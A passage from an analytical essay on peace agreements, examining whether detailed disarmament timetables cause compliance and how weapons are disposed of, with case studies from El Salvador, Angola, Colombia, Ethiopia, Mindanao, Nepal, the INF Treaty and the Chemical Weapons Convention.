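Detail has no effect on either group. Yet the parties carry out 64% of the detailed agreements and 33% of the vague ones, because willing parties sign most of the detailed agreements. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might conclude that detail nearly doubles the chance of success.

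Comparing willing parties only with other willing parties would remove the gap, but researchers cannot observe willingness, so they rely on substitutes such as the cost of the war or whether the parties signed after the fighting had stopped. Suppose one of these substitutes correctly identifies willing and reluctant parties four times out of five. Parties labelled willing would carry out 75% of their detailed agreements and 52% of their vague ones. Those labelled reluctant would carry out 44% and 24%. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to between 20 and 23, and the detail in the agreements would still cause none of it. Controlling for a relevant factor can therefore leave most of the bias in place.

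There is some reason to think that willing parties write more detailed agreements. Walter counted readiness to discuss the details of a transfer of power as one sign that negotiations had been in good faith. Kane and Waszink both treat reluctance to discuss detailed arrangements as a warning sign.

But the bias can also run in the other direction, because the parties that trust each other least may write the most detailed agreements. States usually invest more in building peace when it is hardest to achieve, according to *Peace Time*, Fortna's book on ceasefires between states. The FMLN's insistence on a complex timetable fits this pattern.

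Suppose now that detail raises compliance from 70% to 90% among willing parties and from 20% to 40% among reluctant ones. Suppose also that each group makes 50 agreements, and that reluctant parties write a detailed text 80% of the time but willing parties only 20%. The parties would then carry out 25 of the 50 detailed agreements and 30 of the 50 vague ones, so detail would look harmful even though it helped both groups.

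A mediator needs to know which explanation is right. If detail changes behaviour, it is worth drafting a schedule for parties that would not have written one themselves. If willing parties are simply more likely to write detailed agreements, a mediator can still test willingness by offering to discuss dates and numbers. But the test fails if the mediator fills them in, because reluctant parties would then sign a detailed text and ignore it.

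### How to separate the two explanations

Researchers cannot randomly assign detailed texts to civil wars, but they could compare clauses within the same agreement, where the signatories and the war are the same. This comparison gives a mixed result for Aceh. GAM met its exact target for weapons and the vague promises on reintegration ran late, but the autonomy law was also late despite its exact deadline.

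The Matrix would allow the same comparison on a larger scale, because its 34 agreements contain 724 provisions, each with its own implementation score. Coders would have to grade each provision's precision from the signed text, without knowing what happened afterwards. They would also have to compare provisions on similar subjects, since peacekeeping and media reform have such different implementation records. Even then, it would be uncertain whether precision improves implementation, because parties may be most exact about promises they already expect to keep.

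The borrowed DDR wording that Rusch describes offers another possible way to test whether detail improves implementation. If one mediator's standard draft contains dates and another's does not, some of the difference in detail comes from the mediators' habits instead of the parties' intentions. A researcher could compare how often agreements based on each draft were carried out. The comparison would be misleading if the mediators whose drafts contain dates also brought more money or monitors, or worked on easier wars.

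Single cases can also show whether a deadline influenced anyone. Kane recounts that Walter examined the 17 negotiated conflicts this way and found that the arrival and departure of outside forces closely followed the progress of the agreements. Signs that a timetable had influence would be handovers that cluster before each deadline, or a party that cites the schedule to demand a late delivery. In Aceh, the monitors accepted slightly more than the quota of 210 weapons in each of the first three months. GAM seems to have been keeping to the schedule, although this doesn't show what it would have done without one.

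Lippert's doctoral dissertation, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), tests whether agreements do better when states delegate implementation to an outside body, but does not test the effect of precision. It assesses 37 agreements since 1918 that limited conventional weapons or where states could station them. Lippert rates 18 as successes, 4 as moderately successful and 10 as failures, and says political change overtook the other 5. The dissertation suggests that delegation can help.

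Two of Lippert's ratings are weak evidence against the idea that detailed agreements are carried out more often. Lippert counts the 1919 Treaty of Versailles as a failure, although it set exact limits on Germany's forces. The plan that ended the 2008 war in Georgia is rated a success, although it had only six points. But Germany had little choice about signing the treaty, and an agreement can count as successful when war does not return, even if the parties have not kept every promise.

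Palik's 2025 work on civil wars codes how precise DDR provisions are, which most earlier studies did not do. Combining those codes with the Matrix's yearly scores would show whether parties carry out precise disarmament promises more fully than vague ones. But the two datasets have at most 34 agreements in common, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

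## How precise should the timetable be?

Most statistical studies record a timetable as either present or absent, but negotiators can write one in several ways. They can name calendar dates, count days from a start date, make one side's step wait for the other's, or set a percentage for each stage. Many agreements combine these methods. In Aceh the parties fixed the dates, made each troop withdrawal wait for a handover of weapons, and later divided the 840 weapons into quarters.

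### Four forms and how they fail

**Calendar dates** are the easiest deadlines to check. Once 31 October has passed, a party that wants to stall cannot claim that its 31 October deadline is still to come. But a calendar date does not change when the work leading up to it runs late. If an agreement requires fighters to be in camps by August and schedules an election for a year later, the election date stays the same even if the camps are long delayed.

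**Counting days from a start date** helps when negotiators don't know when their agreement will take effect, which is often the case because a parliament or the voters may have to approve it. If every deadline is a number of days after "D-Day", a late approval moves the whole schedule without changing the intervals. States used this method in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose destruction deadlines run from its entry into force. This method fails when the parties disagree about which event starts the count, or when one of them can delay that event.

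**Reciprocal steps** protect a party from disarming and getting nothing in return. For example, the rebels hand over some weapons, the government passes a law, and the rebels hand over more. The process can deadlock, since each side can say it is waiting for the other. Someone also has to decide whether a step has happened, and some steps depend on a court, parliament or foreign army that never signed the agreement.

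**Percentages per stage** stop a party from offering a few token rifles and leaving the rest to the final week, but they only work with a reliable total. If an agreement requires a quarter of "all weapons" rather than 250 out of a known 1,000, a party can reduce its quota by declaring fewer weapons. A party can also meet its early quotas by handing over its least useful weapons first.

### What a staged exchange protects

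Suppose a rebel movement has 1,000 weapons and the government has promised it four political steps: an amnesty, a land law, a new police force and legal status as a party. If the movement hands over all its weapons at once and the government then does nothing, the movement has disarmed without getting anything in return. If it hands over 250 at a time and waits for a political step after each stage, it can stop as soon as the government fails to take one.

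| Government defaults after stage | Weapons handed over | Political steps received | Weapons given with no matching step | Weapons still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 750 |
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 250 | 500 |
| 3 | 750 | 2 | 250 | 250 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 3 | 250 | 0 |

The movement loses 250 weapons if a default comes at any of the four stages. Ten stages would reduce the loss to 100, but each stage needs its own collection and checks. If these take a month per stage, ten stages take ten months instead of four.

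The last column shows a weakness that equal stages cannot fix. After the fourth handover the movement has nothing left to bargain with, so the government has a strong reason to leave the step it likes least until the end. If the movement expects this, it may refuse the fourth handover. The government may then see less point in delivering the third step, and the earlier exchanges can fail in turn. This is the commitment problem again, and the parties escape it only if something besides the weapons penalizes a default, such as foreign aid that depends on compliance.

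Larger final stages help a little. If the movement hands over 100, 200, 300 and then 400 weapons, it still holds 400 when the government has delivered three of the four steps. But if the government defaults after the last handover, the movement has given up 400 weapons for nothing in return, compared with 250 if the stages were equal.

The example also assumes that the movement declares all its weapons. A movement that owns 1,400 weapons and declares 1,000 can complete all four stages on time and still have 400 left.

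### El Salvador: a detailed calendar that slipped

El Salvador's government and the FMLN gave themselves little time to write their timetable. They had until 10 January 1992, according to the text in Peace Accords Matrix's *Chapultepec Peace Agreement*. If they missed that deadline, both sides had to accept a formula from the UN Secretary-General by 14 January. They signed the final agreement on 16 January.

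The parties set D-Day for 1 February 1992 and the end of the process for 31 October. The disarmament clauses, reprinted in Peace Accords Matrix's *Paramilitary Groups*, required the FMLN to gather its weapons at 15 locations between day 6 and day 30. Fighters could keep their personal weapons while they stayed there. All other weapons went into warehouses with two locks; the UN mission (ONUSAL) held one key and the local FMLN commander held the other. The FMLN would destroy the weapons at all 15 locations simultaneously, between 15 and 31 October.

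The government also had deadlines, so each side could see what the other had to do and by when. The government had to disband five rapid-deployment battalions (one a month from the sixth month to the tenth), open an academy for a new civilian police force by 1 May, and finish transferring farmland in the former war zones by the end of July.

The parties described the process as one of "predetermined duration" and ruled out substantive negotiations while it ran, but they were soon negotiating. According to the United Nations' history of its mission, the tight timetable and complex issues caused major delays, and the parties revised the timetable on 17 June and again on 19 August. The police academy opened on 1 September, four months late. Peace Accords Matrix's *Detailed Implementation Timeline* shows that both sides also concentrated their forces late.

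Under the June revision, the FMLN had to start returning its fighters to civilian life by 30 June, and the first fifth of them left on that day. Envío's *More Stops and Starts* (1992), a report in a Central American University magazine, says that the government had given these fighters legal papers but no land, farm credit or scholarships, and that many went back to the camps. The FMLN did not release the next group on 31 July as agreed.

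On 30 September the FMLN told the UN that it would suspend demobilization until the government had new dates for land transfers and other overdue steps. The original timetable had linked the two sides' commitments, and the FMLN wanted to keep that link. Wrobel and de Oliverra (1997), in *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, report that its leaders argued they would lose all leverage if they disarmed while the government fell behind. The government accused the FMLN of stalling and of lying about its weapons.

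The Secretary-General proposed a solution to the land issue on 13 October, and both sides accepted it within three days. By then the FMLN could not finish demobilizing by the end of the month. Only 40% of its fighters had returned to civilian life by 19 October, according to *Ceremony in El Salvador marks formal end to 12-year conflict*. On 23 October the Secretary-General proposed a new deadline of 15 December. The government objected to parts of the plan and stopped reducing its own army, so two senior UN officials flew in to save the plan.

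The compromise set out the order of steps more explicitly. According to Peace Accords Matrix, the FMLN agreed to gather its weapons by 30 November and start destroying them on 1 December, and the government would resume disbanding its units once the FMLN had destroyed the weapons. The war formally ended on 15 December, a day after the FMLN became a legal party. But the FMLN still held back its last declared weapons and said it would destroy them only if the government carried out its side of the agreement. The two sides settled the dispute on 4 February 1993, and the FMLN destroyed the last declared weapons inside the country on 11 February, 103 days after the original deadline.

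Wrobel and de Oliverra found no break in the ceasefire during any of this. The staged exchange worked roughly as the 1,000-weapon example suggests it should. When one side fell behind, the other stopped, so neither had to choose between disarming alone and going back to war.

#### The weapons outside the schedule

The timetable covered only the weapons the FMLN had declared. In May 1993 an arms cache exploded in a garage in Managua, Nicaragua. One of the FMLN's five member groups eventually admitted owning it, and the FMLN then revealed more than a hundred others in three countries. ONUSAL certified on 18 August that the FMLN had destroyed their contents.

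Wrobel and de Oliverra give totals that show how much the schedule had missed:

| Period | Firearms and support weapons | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 December 1992 | 6,263 | 61% |
| Later, but before the explosion | 1,242 | 12% |
| After the explosion | 2,725 | 27% |
| Total | 10,230 | 100% |

The gap was far larger for ammunition. The FMLN eventually gave up four million rounds, about 90% of them after the explosion. Senior UN observers had known that the first inventory was incomplete but accepted it in good faith. More exact dates would not have helped, because the FMLN could meet every deadline by handing over only the weapons it had chosen to list.

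The Matrix coders rated El Salvador's timetable as only minimally implemented in 1992. Ten years after signing, the agreement as a whole scored 95.83%, far above the 75% that the average provision reaches. The case illustrates why a missed date is a poor predictor of whether the parties will eventually do what they promised.

### Angola: an election that did not wait

In May 1991, the Angolan government and UNITA, a rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, signed the Bicesse Accords, which also set fixed dates. According to Peace Accords Matrix's *Detailed Timeline*, the ceasefire began on 15 May, both armies had to be in assembly areas by 1 August, and elections were to be held between September and November 1992. The two sides also had to finish merging their forces into a single army by election day.

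The parties met the early dates, which mostly required announcements and committee meetings. The ceasefire and the joint commissions both started on time. The parties did much worse on the dates that required soldiers to give something up. Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* reports that less than 60% of troops were in assembly areas on 22 October 1991, nearly three months after the deadline.

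By 2 September 1992, four weeks before the vote, 45% of government troops and 24% of UNITA's had demobilized. UNITA's figure may be too high, because the 7,257 fighters it covers were only 15% of the 49,800 UNITA had the year before, so the UN must have used a smaller total. The new national army had reached 19% of its planned strength. Peace Accords Matrix reports that both sides kept large stocks of weapons throughout the year.

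The election went ahead on 29 and 30 September, within the agreed window. Two days earlier the two sides had formally dissolved their armies, although much of UNITA's still existed. UNITA left the joint army on 5 October. *Angola* (1994), a paper in the Cadernos do Lumiar series, recounts that Savimbi alleged widespread fraud and that by November the country was back at war. Demobilized UNITA fighters took up arms again.

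In El Salvador, a delay on one side held up the other side's next step. In Angola, the parties tied the army's deadline to the election, but the election could go ahead even if the army missed that deadline. Savimbi could therefore take part in the vote, see the result and still have a force to fight with. The observers' stay was also tied to the election. CSVR's *Peace Accords for Angola Bicesse Accords* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the government asked the Security Council to keep UN observers in the country until the elections, rather than until disarmament was complete.

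Making the election wait for demobilization would also have been risky, because a movement that expected to lose could have postponed the vote for years by keeping its fighters out of the camps. The negotiators would have needed someone with the authority to say which side was causing the delay, and a penalty for that side.

#### Steps with a start but no finish

The second attempt, the Lusaka Protocol of November 1994, had a different kind of schedule, which INCORE's *Annex 3* sets out in days from D-Day, when the parties initialled the text. Their general staffs would meet on day 10, and formal signature would follow on day 15. The first phase of military steps, five in all, would start on day 17, and the second phase, with six, on day 45.

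The steps are carefully ordered. UN peacekeepers would arrive before UNITA left its positions, and government troops could not move into the areas that UNITA vacated. Demobilization would begin only when all of UNITA's forces were in their quartering areas, the camps where they would hand their weapons to the UN. The parties fixed when the second phase would begin, but they gave no date for finishing this work.

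In February 1996, the Los Angeles Times' *Angola Demobilization More Trickle Than Flow* described slow progress in demobilizing Angola's fighters. By that December, more than 15,000 fighters had deserted the quartering areas and UNITA had still not handed over all its arms, according to Angola Peace Monitor's *Military Threat Remains Despite United Nations Optimistic Face* (1996). The Security Council acknowledged these problems but confirmed that its peacekeepers would start to leave in February 1997, and it dropped a threat of sanctions against UNITA.

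Full-scale war returned at the end of 1998 and lasted until 2002, when government forces killed Savimbi. In the settlement that followed (UN Security Council, 2002), the parties listed the quartering and demilitarization of UNITA's forces as tasks left unfinished from Lusaka.

Blaming the missing end date probably gives the drafting too much weight. Even without a deadline, the Security Council could see that 15,000 fighters had left the camps, and it chose to withdraw despite this evidence of a breach. An end date might have made that choice more embarrassing, but UNITA had already missed exact dates under Bicesse and was deliberately hiding an army.

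### Colombia: 180 days from when?

Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas agreed on a ceasefire and disarmament plan in June 2016. Every deadline ran from a single start date:

| Days after the start | What the FARC had to do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Begin moving its units to the agreed zones |
| 7–30 | Bring its weapons stockpiles to the zones |
| 60 | Put the stockpiles in containers under UN supervision |
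| 90 | Hand over 30% of the weapons its fighters carried |
| 120 | Hand over another 30% |
| 150 | Hand over the last 40% |

The UN mission was due to have all the weapons by day 180. The timetable set a larger percentage for the final stage, which left the FARC with 40% of its personal weapons until the last month of handovers.

In October voters narrowly rejected the peace agreement. The two sides signed a revised version on 24 November, and Congress ratified it the following week. *Peace is Ratified. When is “D-Day?”*, a commentary of 1 December 2016, explains the dispute that followed over when the plan's first day, D-Day, should be. The text seemed to make it the day of signature, but neither side accepted that. The government wanted to start counting from ratification. The FARC refused to start until Congress had passed an amnesty law, or was at least close to passing it, because its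 members feared arrest for rebellion as soon as they came out of hiding.

How long the amnesty would take depended on Colombia's Constitutional Court, which was about to rule on whether Congress could use a faster procedure. According to the commentary, D-Day was a few days away with the faster procedure, two or three months away if the Court required a second popular vote first, and six months to a year away if Congress had to use the ordinary procedure. The same 180-day plan could therefore have ended in May 2017 or in May 2018, during a presidential election.

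Meanwhile, thousands of fighters were waiting in camps under a fragile ceasefire. A clash on 13 November had already killed two of them. The commentary warned that every extra day gave members a reason to leave, perhaps for other armed groups.

The two sides ended the dispute that evening with a joint statement that D-Day was 1 December. This put day 150 at 30 April 2017 and day 180 at 30 May, and they missed both dates. The government had not finished building the zones, many guerrillas arrived weeks late, and at the end of May the parties agreed to extend the handover by 20 days. On 26 June, four weeks after day 180, the UN mission confirmed that it had about 7,100 personal weapons.

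The timetable's careful intervals were of little use while nobody knew when they began, and one more sentence in the agreement defining D-Day might have prevented the argument. But the FARC also objected that its fighters would take a risk on day 5 without the legal protection that made the risk acceptable. A clearer definition would have brought that objection into the negotiations earlier, though it would not have removed it.

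### Ethiopia: thirty days to disarm an army

The Ethiopian government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) signed an agreement in Pretoria on 2 November 2022, after two years of war. They gave their senior commanders five days to meet and work out how the TPLF would disarm. The TPLF was to give up its heavy weapons first and finish disarming, light weapons included, within 30 days of signing.

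The commanders met in Nairobi on time, but the 30-day deadline was unrealistic. Tigray had around 270,000 fighters, according to later official plans. Disarming them all by 2 December would have meant processing 9,000 people a day from the day of signature, before anybody had agreed on a procedure or built a camp. In Aceh, monitors had taken three months to process about 1,000 weapons.

The commanders changed the bargain within ten days, agreeing on 12 November that Tigrayan forces would give up their heavy weapons at the same time as foreign troops and Ethiopian forces other than the federal army left the region. This gave the TPLF a reason to delay disarming until those forces withdrew. But the most important foreign troops were Eritrean, and Eritrea had signed neither document, so the federal government had tied disarmament to a withdrawal it could not order.

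Tigrayan forces began handing over heavy weapons in January 2023, in front of African Union monitors. A large programme to demobilize fighters started only in November 2024, almost two years after the date by which all of them should have disarmed. Missing the deadline did not lead the signatories back to full-scale war in that time, but having the deadline did not help either. When nobody can meet a deadline, missing it does not show whether a party is stalling or trying to comply, and once both sides have ignored it, they have to start again without one.

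Negotiators may have included the 30-day deadline because a government that has just suffered heavy losses in a war may need to tell its supporters that the other side will disarm within a month. If so, the deadline helped get the agreement signed but was never likely to be met.

### Mindanao: stages without dates

The Philippine government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which had fought for Muslim self-rule on the southern island of Mindanao, went to the other extreme. In 2014 they agreed that the MILF would decommission its forces in stages tied to political change. After a small ceremonial stage, the MILF would decommission 30% of its fighters and weapons once voters had ratified a law creating a new autonomous region, then another 35%, and then the final 35%.

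The ceremonial stage took place in June 2015 with 145 fighters and 75 weapons. The Philippine Congress then failed to pass the autonomy law. Voters did not ratify one until early 2019, and the second stage began that September. For four years the MILF decommissioned no more fighters or weapons, yet it still complied with the agreement. If the parties had used calendar dates, the MILF would have had to either disarm without autonomy or violate the agreement.

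The wait was easier to bear because the fighting stayed limited. Clayton, Mason and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ceasefires* that the two sides had agreed on a ceasefire very early in their talks. In Colombia, by contrast, the parties formally stopped fighting only after settling the main issues, so a delay at the end strained an untested truce.

By mid-2025 about 26,000 of 40,000 MILF fighters and 4,600 of roughly 7,000 weapons had been decommissioned. In July 2025 the MILF suspended the last stage, which covers some 14,000 fighters and 2,450 weapons. It complained that the government had not given disarmed fighters the economic support it had promised, and the government rejected the complaint. Eleven years after the agreement, about a third of the declared weapons had still not been decommissioned, though this may have changed in 2026.

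The MILF suspended its handovers when it reached the last one because it foresaw the situation in the fourth row of the 1,000-weapon table. After that handover it would have no weapons to bargain with, so it stopped to collect what it was owed. The declared total is also open to doubt. It is about one weapon for every six fighters, whereas the FMLN eventually surrendered 10,230 weapons for 8,430 certified fighters. Either most MILF members on the list were not armed, or the percentages apply to only part of the arsenal.

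### Why the exact date mattered less

The parties missed their final date for disarmament by four weeks in Colombia, more than three months in El Salvador and years in Ethiopia. Armed groups in Northern Ireland also missed a two-year target. War did not resume in any of these four cases. It did resume in Angola, where the parties missed their dates under the Bicesse agreement and had no final date under the Lusaka agreement. A missed deadline is therefore a poor guide to whether a party will finish disarming.

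Exact dates were still useful in El Salvador. When the FMLN stopped demobilizing in September 1992, it could point to land transfers that the government should have completed in July. Without a date, the government could have replied that land reform takes time, and the UN would have found it harder to say who was behind. The parties used the calendar more as a record of each side's obligations than as a schedule, which let them renegotiate specific items without reopening the rest of the agreement.

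Whether a date could be used in this way depended largely on how realistic it was. The Aceh parties allowed three and a half months for GAM to hand over 840 weapons, and GAM finished early. In Ethiopia, the parties kept the five-day deadline for holding a meeting but ignored the 30-day deadline for disarming an army. Negotiators can test a date before they sign by dividing the number of people or weapons by the number of days and asking who would do that much work each day, and where.

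The evidence for linking the two sides' steps is stronger, especially in the contrast between El Salvador and Angola. Both countries' agreements date from the early 1990s, had UN observers and set fixed dates that slipped badly. Each Salvadoran party held back its next steps until the other caught up, whereas the Angolan parties went ahead with an election while the eventual loser still had an army.

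This comparison has limited value because the wars were different. Wrobel and de Oliverra describe a military stalemate in El Salvador, where a 1989 rebel offensive had shown that the government could not win, and the United States had halved its military aid to push the government towards a settlement. Both sides had good reasons to repair a broken timetable. Savimbi, by contrast, evidently thought he could still gain by fighting. Better sequencing would have left him fewer soldiers to fight with, but he might have refused to take part.

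Reciprocal steps also have a drawback, as seen in Mindanao. They protect each party from being cheated, but they also let either party stop the process whenever it has a grievance. An agreement that relies on them alone may survive without ever being fully carried out.

Negotiators therefore benefit from deciding in advance what happens when a step is late. In El Salvador, the Secretary-General was left to propose new dates, and it took three rounds of changes and an emergency visit to agree on them. Negotiators could instead agree beforehand that if a land transfer is 45 days late, for example, the matching handover moves by 45 days. A monitor would decide who caused the delay and would have to approve any longer extension. The parties could also list the events that cannot go ahead until disarmament reaches a certain point, most importantly an election. In Colombia, negotiators would also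 have needed to specify what event starts the timetable if a court or parliament delays the law on which everything else depends.

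## Must the agreement say what happens to the weapons?

A timetable sets when fighters give up their weapons, but someone must also decide what happens to the weapons afterwards. Liberia's factions left that out of their agreements in the 1990s, which let Charles Taylor put off destroying the collected weapons once he was president. Negotiators can avoid this by naming a disposal method. But the method may later prove too expensive or unpopular to carry out, and a party that wants to change it may need the other side's permission.

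### Four ways to dispose of a weapon

The UN's *4.10 Disarmament*, which distinguishes disposal from destruction, makes destruction the preferred method after civil wars. Destroying a rifle usually costs less than storing and guarding it properly, and nobody can steal it afterwards. Most programmes cut small arms into pieces because they have no steel furnace to melt them in. Each weapon needs at least three cuts, since a badly cut gun can supply parts for another. Burning rifles with kerosene or crushing them under a tracked vehicle is more spectacular, but some parts may still work, so a crew has to destroy them again. Ammunition is more dangerous to destroy and needs specialists.

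Locked storage keeps the weapons intact, which can reassure fighters who fear that the war will resume. It also creates work for as long as it lasts. Under the UN standard, staff should count the weapons every week, compare at least a tenth of the serial numbers with the records, and check every weapon twice a year. Storage should also be as short as possible under the standard, because of the risk of theft and explosions.

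Governments may prefer to transfer the weapons to their own forces, particularly if rebels looted them from state armouries or an embargo makes new ones hard to buy. UN staff are not allowed to hand weapons to forces that appear to be committing grave violations of humanitarian or human rights law. Even an army that obeys the law takes on guns that don't match its standard equipment, and ammunition of unknown origin can be extremely hazardous. Rebels may find a transfer the hardest option to accept, because it arms the people they were fighting.

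Conversion turns a weapon into something else. Colombia's government and the FARC agreed to use the guerrillas' weapons for three monuments, one at the United Nations in New York. Museums can display guns that a technician has permanently disabled, although criminals may restore them if the work is poor. Some military vehicles have civilian uses, but the market for them is very limited.

| Method | Can it be reversed? | What a monitor has to do | Cost for small arms | Main danger | What it suggests about defeat |
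|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | No, if the crew does it properly | Watch it once and record each item | Low | Explosions and pollution, mainly from ammunition | Can look like surrender if only one side does it |
| Locked storage | Yes | Keep checking until the storage ends | Rises with time | Theft and explosions | Little, especially if both sides store weapons |
| Transfer to the state | The state can use the weapons at once | Count them at handover, then track them inside the army | Low at first, with upkeep later | Abuse by the new owner, unstable ammunition | The most |
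| Conversion | Depends on how thorough it is | Inspect the altered item | Varies | Somebody restores the weapon | Little, and a monument can honour both sides |

When two parties distrust each other, each wants to be able to recover its own weapons but wants the other side to lose its weapons permanently.

The costs in the table are for rifles. Destroying nerve gas or plutonium requires a plant that may take a decade to build, so negotiators who choose a method for these materials are in effect choosing a timetable too.

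### Nepal: a lock the Maoists could open

Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels chose storage in a separate arms agreement, signed on 8 December 2006, 17 days after their peace accord. PA-X's *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), an entry in a University of Edinburgh database, reproduces much of the text. The Maoists would keep their weapons in white containers at seven main camps, with a list of each weapon's type, calibre and serial number.

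The UN supplied a single lock for each container, and the Maoist camp commander kept the key. He could rearm his troops in minutes, but not without the UN knowing. A UN camera covered the site day and night, and a device on the door recorded every opening. If anyone opened a container outside an inspection, sirens went off in both the UN office and the commander's. In El Salvador, by contrast, neither the FMLN nor the UN could open the double-locked warehouses alone.

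The Nepal Army had to store as many weapons as the Maoists did. This did little to weaken the army, which had far more weapons, but it meant that neither side looked beaten. The Maoists could also keep 525 guns outside the storage containers for guard duty, 30 at each main camp and 15 at each of 21 satellite camps. That was about 15% of the 3,475 Maoist weapons the UN later registered.

Home-made bombs were too dangerous for this arrangement. The two sides agreed to destroy the unstable ones immediately and keep the others under guard, away from the camps, until they had worked out a schedule with the UN for destroying them.

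By late December the UN had placed containers at four of the camps, according to IRIN (2006), a UN news service. Deciding what would finally happen to the weapons took far longer. The parties had left it to a special committee and a later agreement to settle which Maoist fighters would join the state's forces, and they argued about it for five years. The UN mission left in January 2011, before the question was settled. The Maoists gave up their keys that September, and in April 2012 the army took over the camps and the weapons.

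The stored weapons therefore ended up with the state, which the Maoists would probably have refused in 2006. By 2012 they had won an election and one of their leaders was prime minister, so the weapons went to an army under a government they led. Keeping the weapons intact allowed time for this political change, but it also left thousands of fighters in camps, with the keys to the stored weapons, through several crises that could have restarted the war.

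### The INF Treaty: instructions for every missile

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. The two governments then had 18 months to eliminate the shorter-range missiles and three years to eliminate the rest.

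They put the disposal rules in a separate protocol, which is available as FAS's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987), a copy from the Federation of American Scientists. It has instructions for each type of missile, launcher and support vehicle, including these:

- For the American Pershing II, burn the missile's stages or blow them up, then burn, crush, flatten or blow up whatever is left. Cut the launcher's chassis into two roughly equal pieces.
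- For the American ground-launched cruise missile, cut the body in two lengthwise and sever the wings and tail.
- For the launcher of the Soviet SS-20, remove the launching gear and cut off at least 0.78 metres of the chassis behind the rear axle.

Most of the cuts had to avoid assembly joints, where a mechanic could easily put the pieces back together. The negotiators wanted inspectors to be able to identify and count what the other side was destroying, and wanted to prevent anyone from restoring it. An inspector could check most of these requirements on the spot with a tape measure. The negotiators did not insist on more damage than they needed, since most of the vehicle survived under the SS-20 rule.

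The two sides had more freedom than these measurements suggest. Each chose its own equipment, and they could agree on a different procedure if it achieved the same result. Each could put 15 missiles on static display after making them unusable. Each could also get rid of up to 100 missiles in the first six months by launching them, but only one at a time, with an inspector present and at least six hours between launches. They could collect only the flight data they needed for safety, so neither could use the launches as weapons tests.

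The negotiators left warheads out of the elimination requirement, so a missile's owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance system before the missile reached the elimination site. Destroying warheads would have been much harder to check, because inspectors would have had to get close to secret designs.

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, which Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) breaks down as 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. The Soviet Union eliminated its last declared SS-20 on 11 May, three weeks before the deadline. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains. But that dispute was about a new Russian cruise missile, not about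 how the two countries had disposed of the old ones.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a free choice of method

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, covers material that is much harder to dispose of. Its members have declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, much of it already inside shells and rockets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines destruction by its result. The chemicals must be converted "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making weapons, and the munitions must become permanently unusable. It bans dumping weapons in water, burying them on land and burning them in open pits. Otherwise each state chooses its own method, as long as it uses specially designed plants, protects people and the environment, and lets inspectors verify the work.

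The deadlines are less flexible. These are the ones for the most dangerous category of weapons:

| Share of stockpile destroyed | Original deadline | When the United States reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | April 2000 | September 1997 |
| 20% | April 2002 | July 2001 |
| 45% | April 2004 | June 2007 |
| 100% | April 2007 | July 2023 |

Member states could extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012. None of the six countries that had declared stockpiles by 2007 met the original date, although Albania, with only 16 tonnes, missed it by less than three months.

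#### Why the United States finished in 2023

In 1985, long before the convention existed, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, and the army chose incineration. Congress also prohibited moving the weapons between states, so the army needed a plant at each of eight depots on the mainland and another on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The communities near the eight mainland depots had reason to care how their local plants worked.

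Many people near the depots feared toxic smoke from incinerators. Opposition was especially well organized in Kentucky, where campaigners wanted the army to neutralize the agents with chemicals instead of burning them. In 1996 Congress blocked money for incinerators at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky and the Pueblo depot in Colorado, and told the Pentagon to test alternatives. The Pentagon chose neutralization for both sites in 2002 and 2003, then slowed the projects because of their rising cost. Pueblo's main plant did not start work until 2016, and Blue Grass followed in 2019.

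The other seven sites finished by January 2012, three months before the extended deadline. Blue Grass and Pueblo held only about 10% of the original stockpile, but they took another eleven years. Workers at Blue Grass destroyed the last weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023.

The army finished neutralizing the agents at depots in Maryland and Indiana by 2008, so the method was not slow in itself. Those depots stored their agents in bulk containers, but Pueblo and Blue Grass had munitions to take apart first, many with explosives inside. Much of the delay came from reopening the choice of method in 1996 and then designing new plants for this harder job. The dispute over method can't explain why the United States missed the 2007 deadline by so much, because the sites with incinerators missed it too.

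If the convention had prescribed incineration, Congress might have built the two incinerators and finished destroying the weapons around 2012. It could also have refused, which would have left the United States in breach over the method as well as the date. Because the convention left the choice of method to each country, Congress could satisfy voters in Kentucky without asking any other government.

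The other members were fairly tolerant of the delay. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let the United States, Russia and Libya continue past the final deadline in return for extra reports and visits. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, finished in September 2017.

### Syria: a deadline before a method

After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria. To avert the bombing, American and Russian diplomats agreed on 14 September that Syria would give up its chemical weapons by mid-2014. They had not yet found a plant or a host country for destroying the weapons, or settled on a technique. Two weeks later, the UN Security Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, made the plan binding.

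Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Destroying most of them in Syria during the civil war was impractical, so they had to leave the country. But the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits its members from transferring chemical weapons to anyone, so the Security Council had to authorize states to take them.

Finding a willing country was harder. Norway declined, and on 15 November the Albanian government refused after days of street protests. The OPCW's council still set detailed deadlines that day. The most dangerous chemicals had to leave Syria by 31 December and nearly all the others by 5 February 2014, and the final deadline for destroying them was 30 June.

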